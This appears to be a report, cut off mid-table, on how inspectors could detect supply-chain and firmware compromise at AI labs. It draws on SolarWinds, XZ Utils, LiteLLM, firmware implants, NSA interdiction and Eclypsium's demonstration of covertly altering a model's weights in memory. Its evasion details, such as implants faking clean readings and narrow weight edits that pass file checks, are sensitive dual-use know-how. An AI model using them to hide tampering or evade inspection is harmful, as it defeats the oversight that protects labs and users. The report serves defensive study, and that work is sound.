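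Six months after the discovery, CISA was still helping some agencies to remove the intruders. The GAO concluded that CISA's work gave "a degree of confidence" that the intruders had gone, but that they might still have hidden access to the networks of agencies and companies. Investigators could not assure victims that their networks were clean, even though the attack was known and descriptions of what to look for had been published. The GAO later warned that the government's ability to detect and investigate threats would remain limited until agencies met all the logging requirements.

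### An inspector at a customer's site in mid-2020

Outside inspectors visiting an Orion customer in June 2020, when nobody outside the attack knew about SUNBURST, would have found a current version of a widely used product with a valid signature. The file's cryptographic hash would have matched the one from SolarWinds and those at other customers' sites, because every customer received the same altered file.

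The server's outgoing traffic was better evidence, and it is what the Justice Department noticed. Inspectors who asked for a list of every outside machine that the Orion server had contacted might have spotted one they did not recognise. This would have been possible only if the customer kept such records and SUNBURST had already become active on the server. Even then, like the department's investigators in June, they would not have been able to explain what they had found.

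Inspectors could have copied Orion's files and studied them on a separate machine, as FireEye did in December 2020 before publishing a detailed account of the back door. But FireEye already had reason to suspect Orion. A customer's network runs hundreds of programs, and inspectors without a lead would have had to study each one the same way.

At the hundred or so sites that the intruders actually entered, login records were more promising evidence than malicious programs. FireEye found that the intruders preferred to use stolen passwords and ordinary remote access, and that they routinely removed their tools, including back doors, once they had these. An inspector who concentrated on finding malicious programs might therefore have found little at the worst-affected sites. FireEye advised defenders to look for an account that appears to move between distant places impossibly fast, and for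 a single machine that logs in to many others under several names. An ordinary on-site inspection could easily include both checks.

A login exposed the operation. Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive, has said that his security staff noticed an employee with two phones registered for logging in, called to ask about the second, and learned that the employee had not registered it. FireEye traced the intrusion back to Orion. On 8 December 2020 it disclosed that somebody had stolen the tools it used to test clients' security. SolarWinds learned of the compromise of Orion on 12 December, and FireEye published its report the next day, nearly nine months after SolarWinds signed the file that FireEye analysed.

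An on-site check can therefore reveal an inherited compromise if the attackers use it and leave traces in places the site controls. Besides FireEye, the customers known to have noticed something odd in 2020 are the two that SolarWinds mentions and perhaps a third, an American think tank. Volexity, another security firm, reported after the discovery that it had been removing the same intruders from the think tank that summer and had suspected the Orion server but could not prove it. That makes three or four of about 109 victims, or around 3%, and only FireEye found the cause. The true share may be higher, since some victims may have noticed something and told nobody. The teams that noticed were also everyday security teams, not inspectors on a dedicated search. Still, 3% is close to the 5% detection rate assumed for inherited compromises in the example of 1,000 labs.

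### XZ Utils, torchtriton and LiteLLM

SolarWinds was a commercial supplier whose customers could not read its code. Open-source software should in principle be harder to tamper with because anyone can read it, and three later cases suggest that this openness helps somewhat.

XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression programs that comes with most versions of Linux. For years a single volunteer maintained it. From 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements, while other accounts, which may also have been fake, complained that the maintainer was too slow and needed help. Jia Tan eventually gained the power to publish releases, and in February and March 2024 issued two containing a back door that affected the service administrators use to log in to Linux machines remotely. A necessary part of the malicious material was present only in the packaged releases, so reviewers,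 who normally read the public repository, would have missed it.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door while he was measuring the speed of a database. Logins on his test machine were using more processing power than they should, and they took about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first compromised release. By then the back door had reached test versions of several Linux systems, though not the stable versions that most organisations run. Canonical delayed the trial release of the next version of Ubuntu by a week to rebuild its packages.

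Freund has said he found the problem by accident. Because the code was open, he could trace the slowdown through other people's software without asking a supplier for permission, which the Justice Department's investigators had to do. But he might not have noticed a faster back door, and a few months later the compromised version would probably have been in ordinary use, including on AI servers.

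The December 2022 attack on PyTorch was cruder. PyTorch's developers kept the genuine torchtriton package on their own download server. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library from which most Python users download software, and the usual installation tool gave PyPI priority. Between 25 and 30 December, people who installed the Linux "nightly" version of PyTorch, an unfinished version released daily, received the attacker's package, which collected information from their machines, including private login keys, and sent it out. The attack did not affect PyTorch's stable releases.

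The attacker did not need to break in to PyTorch. An inspector could have detected the substitution afterwards by comparing a lab's copy of torchtriton with the one on PyTorch's own server. Comparing it with the copy on PyPI would have been misleading, because that was the malicious one. This is the only one of the four cases in which a simple fingerprint check against the right copy would have worked.

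LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programmers connect to many companies' AI models through one interface. It can also run as a central gateway for an organisation, in which case it holds the organisation's credentials for those models. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) reported on 21 October 2026 that version 1.107.0 was malicious, both on PyPI and in ready-made server images. The malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody was using LiteLLM. It stole cloud credentials, private keys and the login files of AI development tools, and could then fetch and run further code.

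Oliver Jensen, LiteLLM's director of security, said that the attacker used three engineers' accounts on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, apparently with stolen access tokens. The attacker started the release from one engineer's account and approved it from another's, which defeated the second-person approval meant to stop anyone from publishing a bad release alone. When the report came out, Jensen's team did not yet know how the tokens had been stolen.

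This was at least LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. The first known attack, in March 2026, was one of a series by a group known as TeamPCP, and its code also ran when Python started. Inspectors who arrived in November, after the second attack, might have found a clean version installed, because PyPI had withdrawn the malicious one, while the attacker still held credentials stolen from the lab. Users were therefore advised to replace every exposed credential as well as go back to an earlier version. An inspection of only the software installed that day would miss the theft, so inspectors would need to see the installation records and ask when the lab last changed its keys.

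### Compromises that nobody has found

Each compromise described here was discovered for a particular reason. The intruders used SUNBURST against a company that investigates break-ins, and an employee there asked about a phone that one of them had registered. The XZ Utils back door ran slowly enough for someone to notice. The PyTorch and LiteLLM attackers put malicious code on a public index, where security firms routinely examine new packages. Compromises that avoid such mistakes are less likely to be discovered, so the known cases are probably easier to notice and more widely distributed than the unknown ones.

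Investigators also can't tell from the known cases how many others there are. Ten known cases imply about ten unknown ones if defenders eventually find half of all compromised software, but about 190 if they find one in twenty, and the ten would look much the same to an investigator either way. The known cases are similarly misleading about how long attacks stay hidden. SUNBURST stayed hidden for nearly nine months, the XZ Utils back door for about five weeks and torchtriton for a few days, but an average of such figures leaves out any attack that is still hidden.

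The gap may be widest for the attack a frontier lab has most reason to fear. A state that wanted one lab's weights could tamper with a single update and send it to that lab alone. With one recipient instead of 18,000, no other customer would have a copy that might behave oddly. All four cases were mass distributions, so none is an example of this.

Security firms investigate many break-ins each year and trace few of them to a compromised update. This is some evidence that supplier tampering is rare, especially in popular software that thousands of people run and examine, but it assumes that investigators recognise a compromised update when they encounter one. The Justice Department's inquiry had ended in July 2020 without finding a cause. If FireEye's staff had not asked an employee about a second phone, the incident might still be recorded as an unexplained connection from a server with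 no known fault.

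## Malware analyses: firmware implants found in use

The attackers in the SUNBURST, XZ Utils, torchtriton and LiteLLM compromises delivered malicious code as ordinary files, which investigators could copy to a separate computer and study. Firmware is harder to obtain. Security companies have found a few firmware implants in real attacks, mostly on office and home computers. Their analyses are the best public evidence of what such implants do and how they reach a machine.

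### Why firmware is hard to inspect

When a computer starts, the processor first runs the startup firmware, which is stored in a memory chip on the motherboard. Most current machines use a type called UEFI, the successor to the BIOS. It prepares the hardware and then loads the operating system, so an implant in the firmware runs before any security program and can alter the operating system while loading it. Any tools that inspectors then start on the computer run on a system the implant may already have changed.

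Because the implant is in the motherboard chip, it survives reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. Guo and Tomlinson note that some UEFI attacks are instead stored in a part of the disk that the computer uses at startup, and replacing the disk should remove those.

Firmware is also hard to read reliably because the request usually passes through the component under suspicion. When a program reads a file, the operating system sends a request to the disk, whose firmware finds the data and returns it. Altered firmware can return whatever its author chose, including a clean copy of itself. In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, an implant in the BMCs of Hewlett Packard servers. It blocked firmware updates while reporting that they had succeeded, so inspectors who relied on the update log would have seen nothing wrong.

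### The Equation Group's hard-drive firmware

*Equation Group* (2015), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes a group of intruders active since at least 2001. Many people believe the group belonged to the NSA. The digital-rights organisation EFF points out that Reuters got this claim from an anonymous former NSA employee.

Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims in over 30 countries. The group normally began with a small implant to assess each target, then installed a larger spying platform on those worth keeping. Two of these platforms included a module that rewrote the firmware of hard drives. If the dates in the files are genuine, the group compiled one module in 2010 and the other in 2013. The first could handle six categories of drive and the second twelve, from makers including Seagate, Western Digital, Samsung and Toshiba. The rewritten firmware let the group keep its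 access after a disk was reformatted, and gave it a storage area on the disk that the operating system could not see.

Only a few of the known victims had this module, and Kaspersky concluded that the group kept it for the most valuable targets or for unusual circumstances. The effort required may be part of the reason, since according to Kaspersky each drive model needs its own altered firmware and an attacker must first obtain the maker's internal documentation.

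The module Kaspersky recovered, which rewrote the drives' firmware, was an ordinary Windows file. Kaspersky (2015) warned that most drives have a function for writing firmware but none for reading it back, so its researchers could not tell which drives the group had altered. An inspector who arrived after the group had deleted the module would have found very little evidence. One of the two platforms also contained a timer that Kaspersky thought would make the platform delete itself after several months without instructions.

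The group compromised drive firmware by running the module on computers it had already infected, and there is no sign that the drive makers were involved. However, the group did tamper with goods on their way to a buyer. Some participants in a scientific conference in Houston received a CD of the proceedings that carried the group's first-stage implant, and Kaspersky also found an altered installation disc for Oracle software. Kaspersky does not know how the group gained access to the conference discs. Neither disc carried the hard-drive module, though the group could have sent it later to any computer that a disc had infected.

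### LoJax, MoonBounce and CosmicStrand

*LoJax* (2018), by the Slovak security company ESET, describes a UEFI startup firmware implant found in use and attributes it to a group known as Sednit or Fancy Bear. The US Department of Justice blames the same group for the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee. To ESET's knowledge, this was the first UEFI implant found in a real attack, though a Chinese company had described an earlier case in 2017. Leaked documents, including some from the NSA, had described implants in startup firmware years before.

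The name LoJax comes from LoJack, an anti-theft program that many laptop makers build into their firmware so that it survives a thief's attempt to wipe the machine. Sednit changed a few dozen bytes in an old copy of LoJack's Windows program so that it contacted Sednit's server instead of the LoJack vendor's. Many antivirus products treated LoJack as trustworthy and ignored it. The security company Arbor Networks described these altered copies in May 2018. Another security company, ESET, then found tools alongside some of them for reading a motherboard's firmware, adding a malicious component and writing the result back. The intruders had done this successfully on at least one computer.

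LoJax imitated a supplier's product, but the evidence suggests that attackers planted it after a break-in. On most of the targeted computers, ESET also found traces of Sednit's other malware. A couple had only LoJax, which ESET thought was a backup way in if the group lost its other access. The targets were mostly government bodies in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe, and Sednit used LoJax far less often than its other tools. The tool that wrote the firmware worked only where the motherboard's protection against rewriting was weak or wrongly configured. Inspectors can check that setting on a lab's servers, and finding a weakness is useful even if nobody has exploited it.

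Kaspersky discovered another implant, MoonBounce, at the end of 2021, through logs from a firmware scanner included in its products since 2019. MoonBounce altered an existing firmware component, whereas LoJax had added one. Inspectors looking for an extra component would have missed it, and would have had to compare the firmware with the maker's copy to find it. Kaspersky found MoonBounce on a single machine, with other malware on the same network. It never established how the implant got there, but assumed that the intruders had installed it remotely.

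Later in 2022 Kaspersky described CosmicStrand, which it had found in the motherboards of private individuals' computers in China, Vietnam, Iran and Russia. It did not know how the implant had reached them. The Chinese firm Qihoo 360 had reported an earlier version in 2017 and suggested that the infected computer's owner might have bought a second-hand motherboard with the implant already inside. Kaspersky could not confirm this, but of these cases it is the closest to an inherited compromise.

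None of these implants is a proven case of a supplier shipping altered firmware. That is some evidence that such cases are rare, but it is limited by how the implants were found. ESET linked LoJax to Sednit partly through the group's other malware, and scanners for startup firmware on customers' PCs caught MoonBounce. An implant added at the factory would arrive with no other malware around it, and a scanner for startup firmware would not check a network card or an accelerator. ESET and Kaspersky sell these scanners and have an interest in making firmware attacks seem threatening, although both reported that the ones they found were rare.

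### Flaws in the controllers of AI servers

Research on the servers that AI labs use has mostly found weaknesses rather than implants. The clearest case of a weakness that attackers have used is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware from American Megatrends. It lets an attacker who can reach the controller over a network bypass its login. The US firmware security company Eclypsium reports its severity as 10 out of 10. In June 2025, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks. The listing does not identify the attackers or their victims, or show whether anyone installed an implant.

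American Megatrends introduced this flaw by mistake, and someone else used it to break in. That makes the flaw easier for inspectors to deal with than deliberate tampering. They can ask which firmware version each controller runs and whether staff can reach the controllers from the ordinary office network. An up-to-date version gives less assurance about the past, since an update closes the flaw but may not remove anything an intruder installed earlier.

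Binarly, another firmware security company, reported two flaws in Supermicro's BMC firmware in September 2025. They are unrelated to the disputed reports of extra chips on Supermicro's boards. A controller should accept new firmware only if it carries the maker's signature, but either flaw let an attacker who already had administrator access make the controller accept altered firmware as genuine. One of the flaws bypassed Supermicro's fix for an earlier problem. Binarly demonstrated both in research and did not report an attack that used them. They still weaken a check that an inspection would rely on, because altered firmware can pass a signature check if the code that performs the check is flawed.

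Eclypsium has warned that flaws in the controllers of NVIDIA's DGX servers could let a remote attacker install a lasting back door and control the models and training data on the machine. It gave no example of such an attack.

According to Eclypsium, cloud companies typically rent whole GPU servers to one customer at a time, and the next customer may inherit anything the previous one left in the firmware. Guo and Tomlinson name this kind of rental as one of two ways an attacker could gain enough control of an AI server to alter its UEFI, the other being an attack on the BMC. The records that would help an inspector, such as who used a server before and how the provider cleaned it, belong to the cloud company.

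### Eclypsium's report on altering a running model

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published research it had done with NVIDIA on changing an AI model's answers by tampering with the machine that runs it. Garland (2026) presented the work for the company in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* as a demonstration of a compromise that ordinary security controls would not detect.

A careful lab compares the fingerprint of its weights file with a trusted record before loading the model. Once the weights are in the memory of the server and its accelerators, a component with enough privileges can change them without altering the file on disk. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's term for the result, an "integrity gap" between the file the lab checked and the running model. SUNSPOT exploited a similar gap by changing the copy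 of Orion's source code that the compiler read while leaving the original clean.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two examples from Eclypsium's researchers. In one, they raised a model's estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would notice nothing. It used NVIDIA's platform but argued that the problem also affects other companies' hardware.

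For an AI lab, a model that writes code may be the more worrying target. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes an example in which a small change makes a model more likely to choose an unsafe software component. Geller also reports that the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers, is the easiest target. An attacker who can take over the operating system does not need a firmware implant, and may leave traces that an ordinary inspection can find.

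Eclypsium sells products that protect against such attacks, and it had joined an NVIDIA programme for start-ups ten months before publishing its findings (Eclypsium, 2025). Two independent hardware security specialists endorsed the findings, and Eclypsium briefed the NSA and CISA. But the demonstrations assume the attacker already controls a privileged part of the machine. They show what such an attacker could do, but give little evidence of how hard it is to gain that control. An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks them.

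One such protection, confidential computing, encrypts a model in memory so that the people who run the data centre cannot read it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats this does not cover, including physical attacks and a compromised administrator of the system that releases the keys. Encryption also would not protect the weights from a compromised accelerator.

Sabotage of this kind can be crude or subtle. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, describes a University of Toronto experiment in which flipping a single bit in a GPU's memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Any lab would notice that, but it could easily overlook a model that behaved normally except when asked about Taiwan. Inspectors could ask the running model and a trusted copy elsewhere the same fixed set of questions and compare the answers. This should expose broad damage, but it would catch a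 narrow change only if one of the questions triggered it.

### What measured boot and firmware scans would reveal

Measured boot is a way of recording which firmware and software a computer used to start. Before each component hands control to the next, it computes the next one's fingerprint and sends it to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the small security chip on which the NSA's acceptance tests also rely. The chip combines the fingerprint with the value it already holds:

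new value = *H*(old value ‖ fingerprint of the component)

*H* is the kind of function that produces the fingerprints, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Until the computer restarts, software can only add further fingerprints to the chip and cannot write a value of its choice. Changing one byte in any component therefore changes the final value, and an implant that runs later in the process cannot erase the record that it was loaded. The chip can also sign the values, so inspectors need not rely on the operating system to report them accurately. Remote attestation uses the same signed values.

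Measured boot records a change without preventing it. Other protections, such as Intel's Boot Guard, make the processor check the first piece of startup firmware before running it. This check also supports measured boot, because the first component measures the others and could report false fingerprints if altered. In 2022 Mark Lechtik, a researcher at Kaspersky, said that manufacturers were gradually adopting both Boot Guard and TPMs.

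A firmware scan reads the firmware and looks for known implants or differences from the maker's copy. The table shows what inspectors could expect from each method.

| Compromise | Measured boot | Firmware scan |
|---|---|---|
| Startup firmware altered after delivery, as with LoJax | The values change, provided the first component is intact | Likely to find it, if the maker's copy is available and the implant does not interfere with the reading |
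| Startup firmware altered by its maker | The values match the maker's list | Finds it only if the implant is already known |
| BMC firmware | Usually not covered by the server's own startup record | Needs a separate tool and the maker's copy |
| Hard-drive firmware | Usually not covered | Most drives offer no way to read it |
| Weights altered in memory | Nothing, because the change comes after startup | Nothing |

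Even where measured boot works well, inspectors need to know which values to expect. Every legitimate update changes them, so an unfamiliar value may mean only that an administrator installed a patch. If the lab recorded the values when each server arrived and after every update, inspectors could check that nobody had changed the startup firmware without a matching entry in the records. They still could not tell whether the firmware was already compromised when the server arrived.

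Inspectors who distrust what a running server returns can switch the server off and read the motherboard's memory chip with their own device. The implant then can't falsify the reading, but each server has to stop work while it is checked. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 servers and 50 carry an implant. Inspectors who read the chips of 20 randomly chosen servers have just under a 10% chance of finding an altered one, and they would have to read about 580 for a 95% chance. Measured boot can cover all 10,000 without stopping any of them, so inspectors might sensibly use it on every server and read the chips only of those with unexplained values.

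## Leaked documents on equipment altered in transit

Kaspersky never learned how MoonBounce or CosmicStrand got onto the computers where it found them. An attacker can put an implant on a machine without breaking into its owner's network by altering the equipment on its way to the buyer, which is called interdiction. Most of what the public knows about interdiction comes from secret US National Security Agency documents that journalists published between 2013 and 2019.

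### The ANT catalog

In December 2013 the German news magazine Der Spiegel published 49 pages of an internal NSA product catalog, dated 2008 and 2009. Most pages describe a tool for spying on a particular kind of equipment. A division called ANT built the tools for the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations (TAO). *Shopping for Spy Gear* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2014), a reprint of the magazine's article, compares the document to a mail-order catalog, with prices from nothing to $250,000.

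The reporters have not identified their source. Many people assumed it was Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor whose leaks had begun that June. But James Bamford, who writes about US intelligence agencies, searched Snowden's documents and found no reference to the catalog, which suggests that someone else leaked it.

The NSA declined to comment, so nobody has officially confirmed that the pages are genuine, but later discoveries support them. In 2015 Kaspersky described the Equation Group's modules for rewriting hard-drive firmware, which worked on drives from several of the makers named in the catalog. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools, some with names that appear in the catalog. The matching names are weaker evidence than Kaspersky's findings because a forger could have copied them from Der Spiegel.

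The sheets in the NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008) cover almost every layer of a computer and the network around it. The table gives an example from each.

| Layer | Example and target | Way of installing it | Status on the sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup firmware | DEITYBOUNCE, Dell servers | Remotely or by interdiction | Released and deployed |
| Main board, with startup firmware | IRONCHEF, an HP server | Interdiction | Ready for delivery |
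| Add-in card | GINSU, desktop PCs | Interdiction | Released and deployed |
| Hard-drive firmware | IRATEMONK, drives from Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung | Remotely or by interdiction | Released and deployed |
| Firewall firmware | JETPLOW, Cisco firewalls | Remotely, if another NSA implant was already there | Widely deployed |
| Router firmware | HEADWATER, Huawei routers | Remotely | Ready for deployment |
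| USB plug | COTTONMOUTH-I, PCs | Not given | Available from January 2009 |
| Phone software | DROPOUTJEEP, iPhones | By hand, with a remote method planned | In development |

At least six sheets list interdiction as a way to install the tool they describe. Four of these tools are software or altered firmware, which the NSA could also install remotely. IRONCHEF and GINSU need extra hardware inside the machine, and their sheets list no other way to install them.

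### Two implants for servers

DEITYBOUNCE altered the BIOS, the startup firmware of that period, so that a Dell server would reinstall the NSA's spying software after its owner had removed it. *DEITYBOUNCE* (Schneier, 2014), a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, transcribes the NSA's sheet on the implant, which covers four server models and six versions of their BIOS. The NSA could choose how often the implant acted, so an inspector who restarted the server once might have seen nothing. According to the sheet, someone without technical training could install DEITYBOUNCE during interdiction, since experts had done the technical work in advance.

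IRONCHEF combined an altered BIOS with a small radio device on the board of an HP ProLiant server. Schneier (2014), in *IRONCHEF*, takes the sheet's phrase "through interdiction" to mean that the NSA had to intercept the computer physically in transit. The NSA also installed an ordinary spying program on the server. An administrator who deleted that program would have had good reason to think the incident was over, but the agency could use the radio link to find out why it had been removed and then reinstall it from a listening post.

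A review of the lab's outgoing traffic would also miss IRONCHEF, because it could communicate by radio instead of over the network. Inspectors would have to survey radio signals around the servers or open the cases to find it. The sheet gives no data rate, so it is unclear whether such a link could carry the weights of a large model out of a building. It might be fast enough to control an implant that does its damage inside.

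The catalog shows a radio module for implants in several shapes, one of them about 16 millimetres square. An inspector who opened the case could spot a module of that size if they knew which parts the maker had put on the board. Two readers who discussed IRONCHEF on Schneier's blog, neither of whom had seen the implant, disagreed about whether inspection would work. One thought that regular hardware inspections would defeat such implants. The other, who claimed to have worked as a technician for a computer maker, replied that nobody can tell when a skilled person has replaced a chip.

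### How the NSA altered shipments

The clearest account of interdiction is the NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article by the head of the agency's Access and Target Development department for its internal newsletter. The article became public in May 2014, according to the ACLU (2014), a US civil-liberties group.

NSA staff intercept shipments of servers, routers and other network equipment on their way to a target and redirect them to a secret location. There, TAO employees install beacon implants, which later contact the NSA and give it access to the target's network. They then repack the equipment and send it on to its original destination. The department head called these "some of the most productive operations in TAO" because they placed access points in advance inside networks that were hard to enter by other means.

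In one recent case, a beacon made contact only after several months. The NSA then used it to gain further control of the device and survey the network. Inspectors visiting the site before that contact would probably have found no suspicious traffic, however good its logs were.

Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who received Snowden's documents, wrote in *How the NSA tampers with US-made internet routers* (2014) that the agency routinely tampered with equipment leaving the United States and repacked it "with a factory seal". The newsletter article mentions repacking but not a seal, and gives no figures for how often the NSA did this.

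The slide in The Intercept's *NSA Supply Chain Attack From PMR 4-24-13* (2019) describes an overseas operation in more detail, although The Intercept blacked out the names. NSA analysts discovered that a target was planning a classified internet-telephone network, and they found and tracked its equipment order. A joint team from the NSA and a partner agency then intercepted the equipment abroad. The partner needed certain documents to copy the original packing, and the analysts supplied them from computers that the NSA could already access. An intact box is therefore weak evidence that nobody has opened it. According to the slide, the outcome was that the NSA now understood how the target bought its hardware, but the slide does not record whether an implant ever worked.

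Der Spiegel's *Inside TAO-Tailored Access Operations* (2013) adds that the NSA called its workshops "load stations". It also reports that the NSA expected to have implants on about 85,000 computers by the end of 2013, and that TAO installed by far the majority of them over the internet rather than through interdiction.

These documents are about the United States because that is where the leaks came from. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, which draws on other classified documents, concludes that the danger of China compromising hardware supply chains is also very real.

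### What the manufacturers said

Der Spiegel's reporters found nothing in the documents to suggest that the manufacturers had helped the NSA or knew about the implants. Cisco told them that it "does not work with any government to modify our equipment". Western Digital, Juniper Networks and Huawei said they knew of no such modifications. Dell at first said only that it complied with the laws of the countries where it operates, but its security chief, John McClurg, then denied that the company worked with any government to make its products vulnerable. SecurityWeek quoted both him and Cisco's security chief, John Stewart, who said Cisco was deeply concerned and seeking more information.

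The denials are weak evidence, because a company that had secretly helped the NSA would probably have issued them too. The use of interdiction is better evidence that manufacturers were not involved, since an agency with a manufacturer's help could have had the equipment altered at the factory and would have had less need to divert parcels. Even so, it might have preferred to alter one buyer's order, because tampering with a whole production run is more likely to attract attention. One reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that Dell's statement did not rule out the company having given the NSA source code and technical specifications, which the agency could have used to develop the implants itself.

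### How much the documents prove

The catalog is good evidence that the NSA had built many of these tools and intended to use them, but poor evidence of how often it used them. The status lines range from "widely deployed" for JETPLOW to "Has not been deployed" for GOPHERSET, a phone implant. IRONCHEF was ready for delivery, but nothing on its sheet shows that anyone ordered it. None of the sheets gives the number of machines altered or describes what the NSA learned from them.

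Many of the software implants were free to other NSA staff, presumably because copying them cost nothing. Fifty COTTONMOUTH-I plugs cost just over $1 million, or about $20,300 each. The sheets that quote batch prices for hardware implants list batches of 25 to 100 units, so the NSA probably expected to use dozens of each, not thousands.

Der Spiegel also reported that TAO carried out 279 operations worldwide in 2010, the year of the newsletter article. If that figure includes interdictions, there were at most a few hundred interdiction operations that year, although one operation might have involved several shipments.

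The catalog is also about 18 years old. Appelbaum and colleagues noted that some of the servers it lists were no longer on the market, and Dark Reading's *NSA Elite Hacking Team Operations Exposed* noted that the agency's current tools were unknown because the catalog was old. None of the published sheets describes an implant for an AI accelerator.

An agency that wanted to make such an implant would have to tailor it to particular versions of the target's firmware or software. DEITYBOUNCE worked only with the BIOS versions on its list, and a tool for Juniper firewalls could survive a software upgrade only if the NSA already knew the new version. Kaspersky reached a similar conclusion about hard drives. However, an AI lab may fill a data centre with thousands of identical servers, and an implant made for one would work on all of them.

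### Where the evidence would be

If someone alters a server in transit, the manufacturer's records are still accurate, because the server left the factory as designed. The buyer's records are accurate too, so inspectors would find nothing irregular at either site. The alteration took place between the two sites, in a workshop whose location the inspectors do not know and which may belong to the state that sent them.

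Some checks work better against equipment altered in transit than they did against SUNBURST, because the supplier still has a clean copy of the firmware. Comparing a server's startup chip with that copy should reveal an implant like DEITYBOUNCE. Tests on delivery could miss an added device that never identifies itself to the server. The lab's measured-boot records are less useful because they begin after the alteration.

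Inspectors can also sample by consignment to catch equipment altered in transit. Suppose a data centre received its 10,000 servers in 200 consignments of 50, and someone altered every server in one consignment. If inspectors read the startup chips of 200 servers chosen at random, they have about a 64% chance of including an altered one, but they are certain to include one if they choose one server from each consignment. If the attacker altered only one server, either method has a 2% chance of picking it. Sampling by consignment requires delivery records that show which servers arrived together, which a lab can easily keep.

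The carrier's records may contain further evidence, such as an unexplained stop or a delay of several days. But delays are common, so such evidence could at best help inspectors choose which shipments to examine first.

### Trackers in shipments of AI servers

Reuters reported in *Uncle Sam is Watching* (August 2025) that US authorities had also hidden location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that authorities placed trackers only in selected shipments under investigation. Five people in the AI server trade said they knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro that contained NVIDIA and AMD chips.

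The trackers were usually in the packaging. Two of the people in the trade described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with NVIDIA chips that had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities did this, when they began, or where along the route they installed the devices. Dell said it was not aware of any such government programme. Super Micro would not discuss its security practices, and NVIDIA declined to comment.

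The practice of planting devices in shipments dates back to at least 1985, when US customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate of export-controlled equipment from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it. Today, export enforcement agents sometimes get a judge's warrant to install a tracker and sometimes only administrative approval. They may or may not tell the company selling the goods.

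These trackers report where a box is so that investigators can build a case against smugglers, whereas the NSA's implants were meant to spy on the eventual user for as long as possible. Nothing in Reuters' account suggests that the trackers could read data, change a program or give anyone control of a server. But in both cases a government agency adds a device to genuine goods, perhaps without telling the manufacturer. The Reuters report is therefore evidence that a state can get inside AI servers before delivery, but not that any state has used this access to steal model weights.

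A search can find some trackers hidden in servers. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly checked diverted servers for trackers, and another person had seen images and videos of resellers removing them. Some of the trackers were about the size of a smartphone. In a US criminal case, prosecutors quoted a message telling a defendant to look carefully for a tracker on a shipment of servers. The resellers knew what they were looking for and were free to take the machines apart, but their searches would not have revealed altered firmware.

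US lawmakers have proposed a more open way to track chips. *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (Reuters, May 2025) described plans for a law to verify the location of AI chips after sale. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in August 2025 proposed "chip security mechanisms" to help detect smuggling and protect chips from tampering. If the law required a location check and the manufacturer documented it, inspectors would at least know to expect it.

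In July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned NVIDIA over fears that its chips contained back doors, which the company strongly denies. An inspector who found a small transmitter inside a lab's server would face a similar doubt about whether it was a tracker left over from a smuggling investigation or part of a spying operation, and the agency that put it there might refuse to say.

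## Disputed reports of tampered server hardware and AI chips

The best-known report of tampered server hardware appeared in October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek said that Chinese operatives had hidden spy chips on motherboards from Supermicro, a Californian company that makes server parts. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied it, and the dispute remains unresolved. The report lacks the kind of evidence available in other cases, such as footage of resellers removing trackers from AI servers and NSA documents describing the agency's own implants. In July 2025 the Chinese government raised a similar suspicion about NVIDIA's chips, which is also unresolved.

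### Bloomberg's account

According to Fleishman (2018), in *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story*, Bloomberg's reporters wrote that the Chinese military had designed a small chip and inserted it into server boards through secret design changes at the factory. The boards were for Elemental, which made video-compression servers using Supermicro hardware. The chip could supposedly subvert the operating system and send data to servers under Chinese control. DCD, a data-centre trade publication, adds that the chips were about the size of a grain of rice. Amazon supposedly discovered them while considering buying Elemental, and Apple supposedly found one too. Bloomberg's account involved almost 30 companies, most of which the magazine did not name, according to Krebs on Security (2018).

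If the account is right, the compromise was inherited from the factory, so two boards from the same production run might show no differences. Investigators would have to compare a board with its intended design.

Bloomberg told Fleishman that its reporters had conducted more than 100 interviews over more than a year, and that 17 sources, including government officials and company insiders, had "confirmed the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks". All 17 were anonymous, and it is unclear from this wording how many of them confirmed that the chips existed or had seen one.

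Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware specialist whom the article quoted by name, had only explained to the reporters how such an implant might work in theory. He later said that the scenario in the article "didn't make sense" and that its details seemed to have come from his own hypothetical descriptions. This is a serious problem for the story, because if his example shaped the questions the reporters asked other sources, those sources' agreement was not independent and counts for much less.

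### The denials

Apple and Amazon disputed specific facts, most of which documents could confirm or refute. By contrast, companies often answer such stories with brief, noncommittal statements.

| Bloomberg's claim | The company's reply | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
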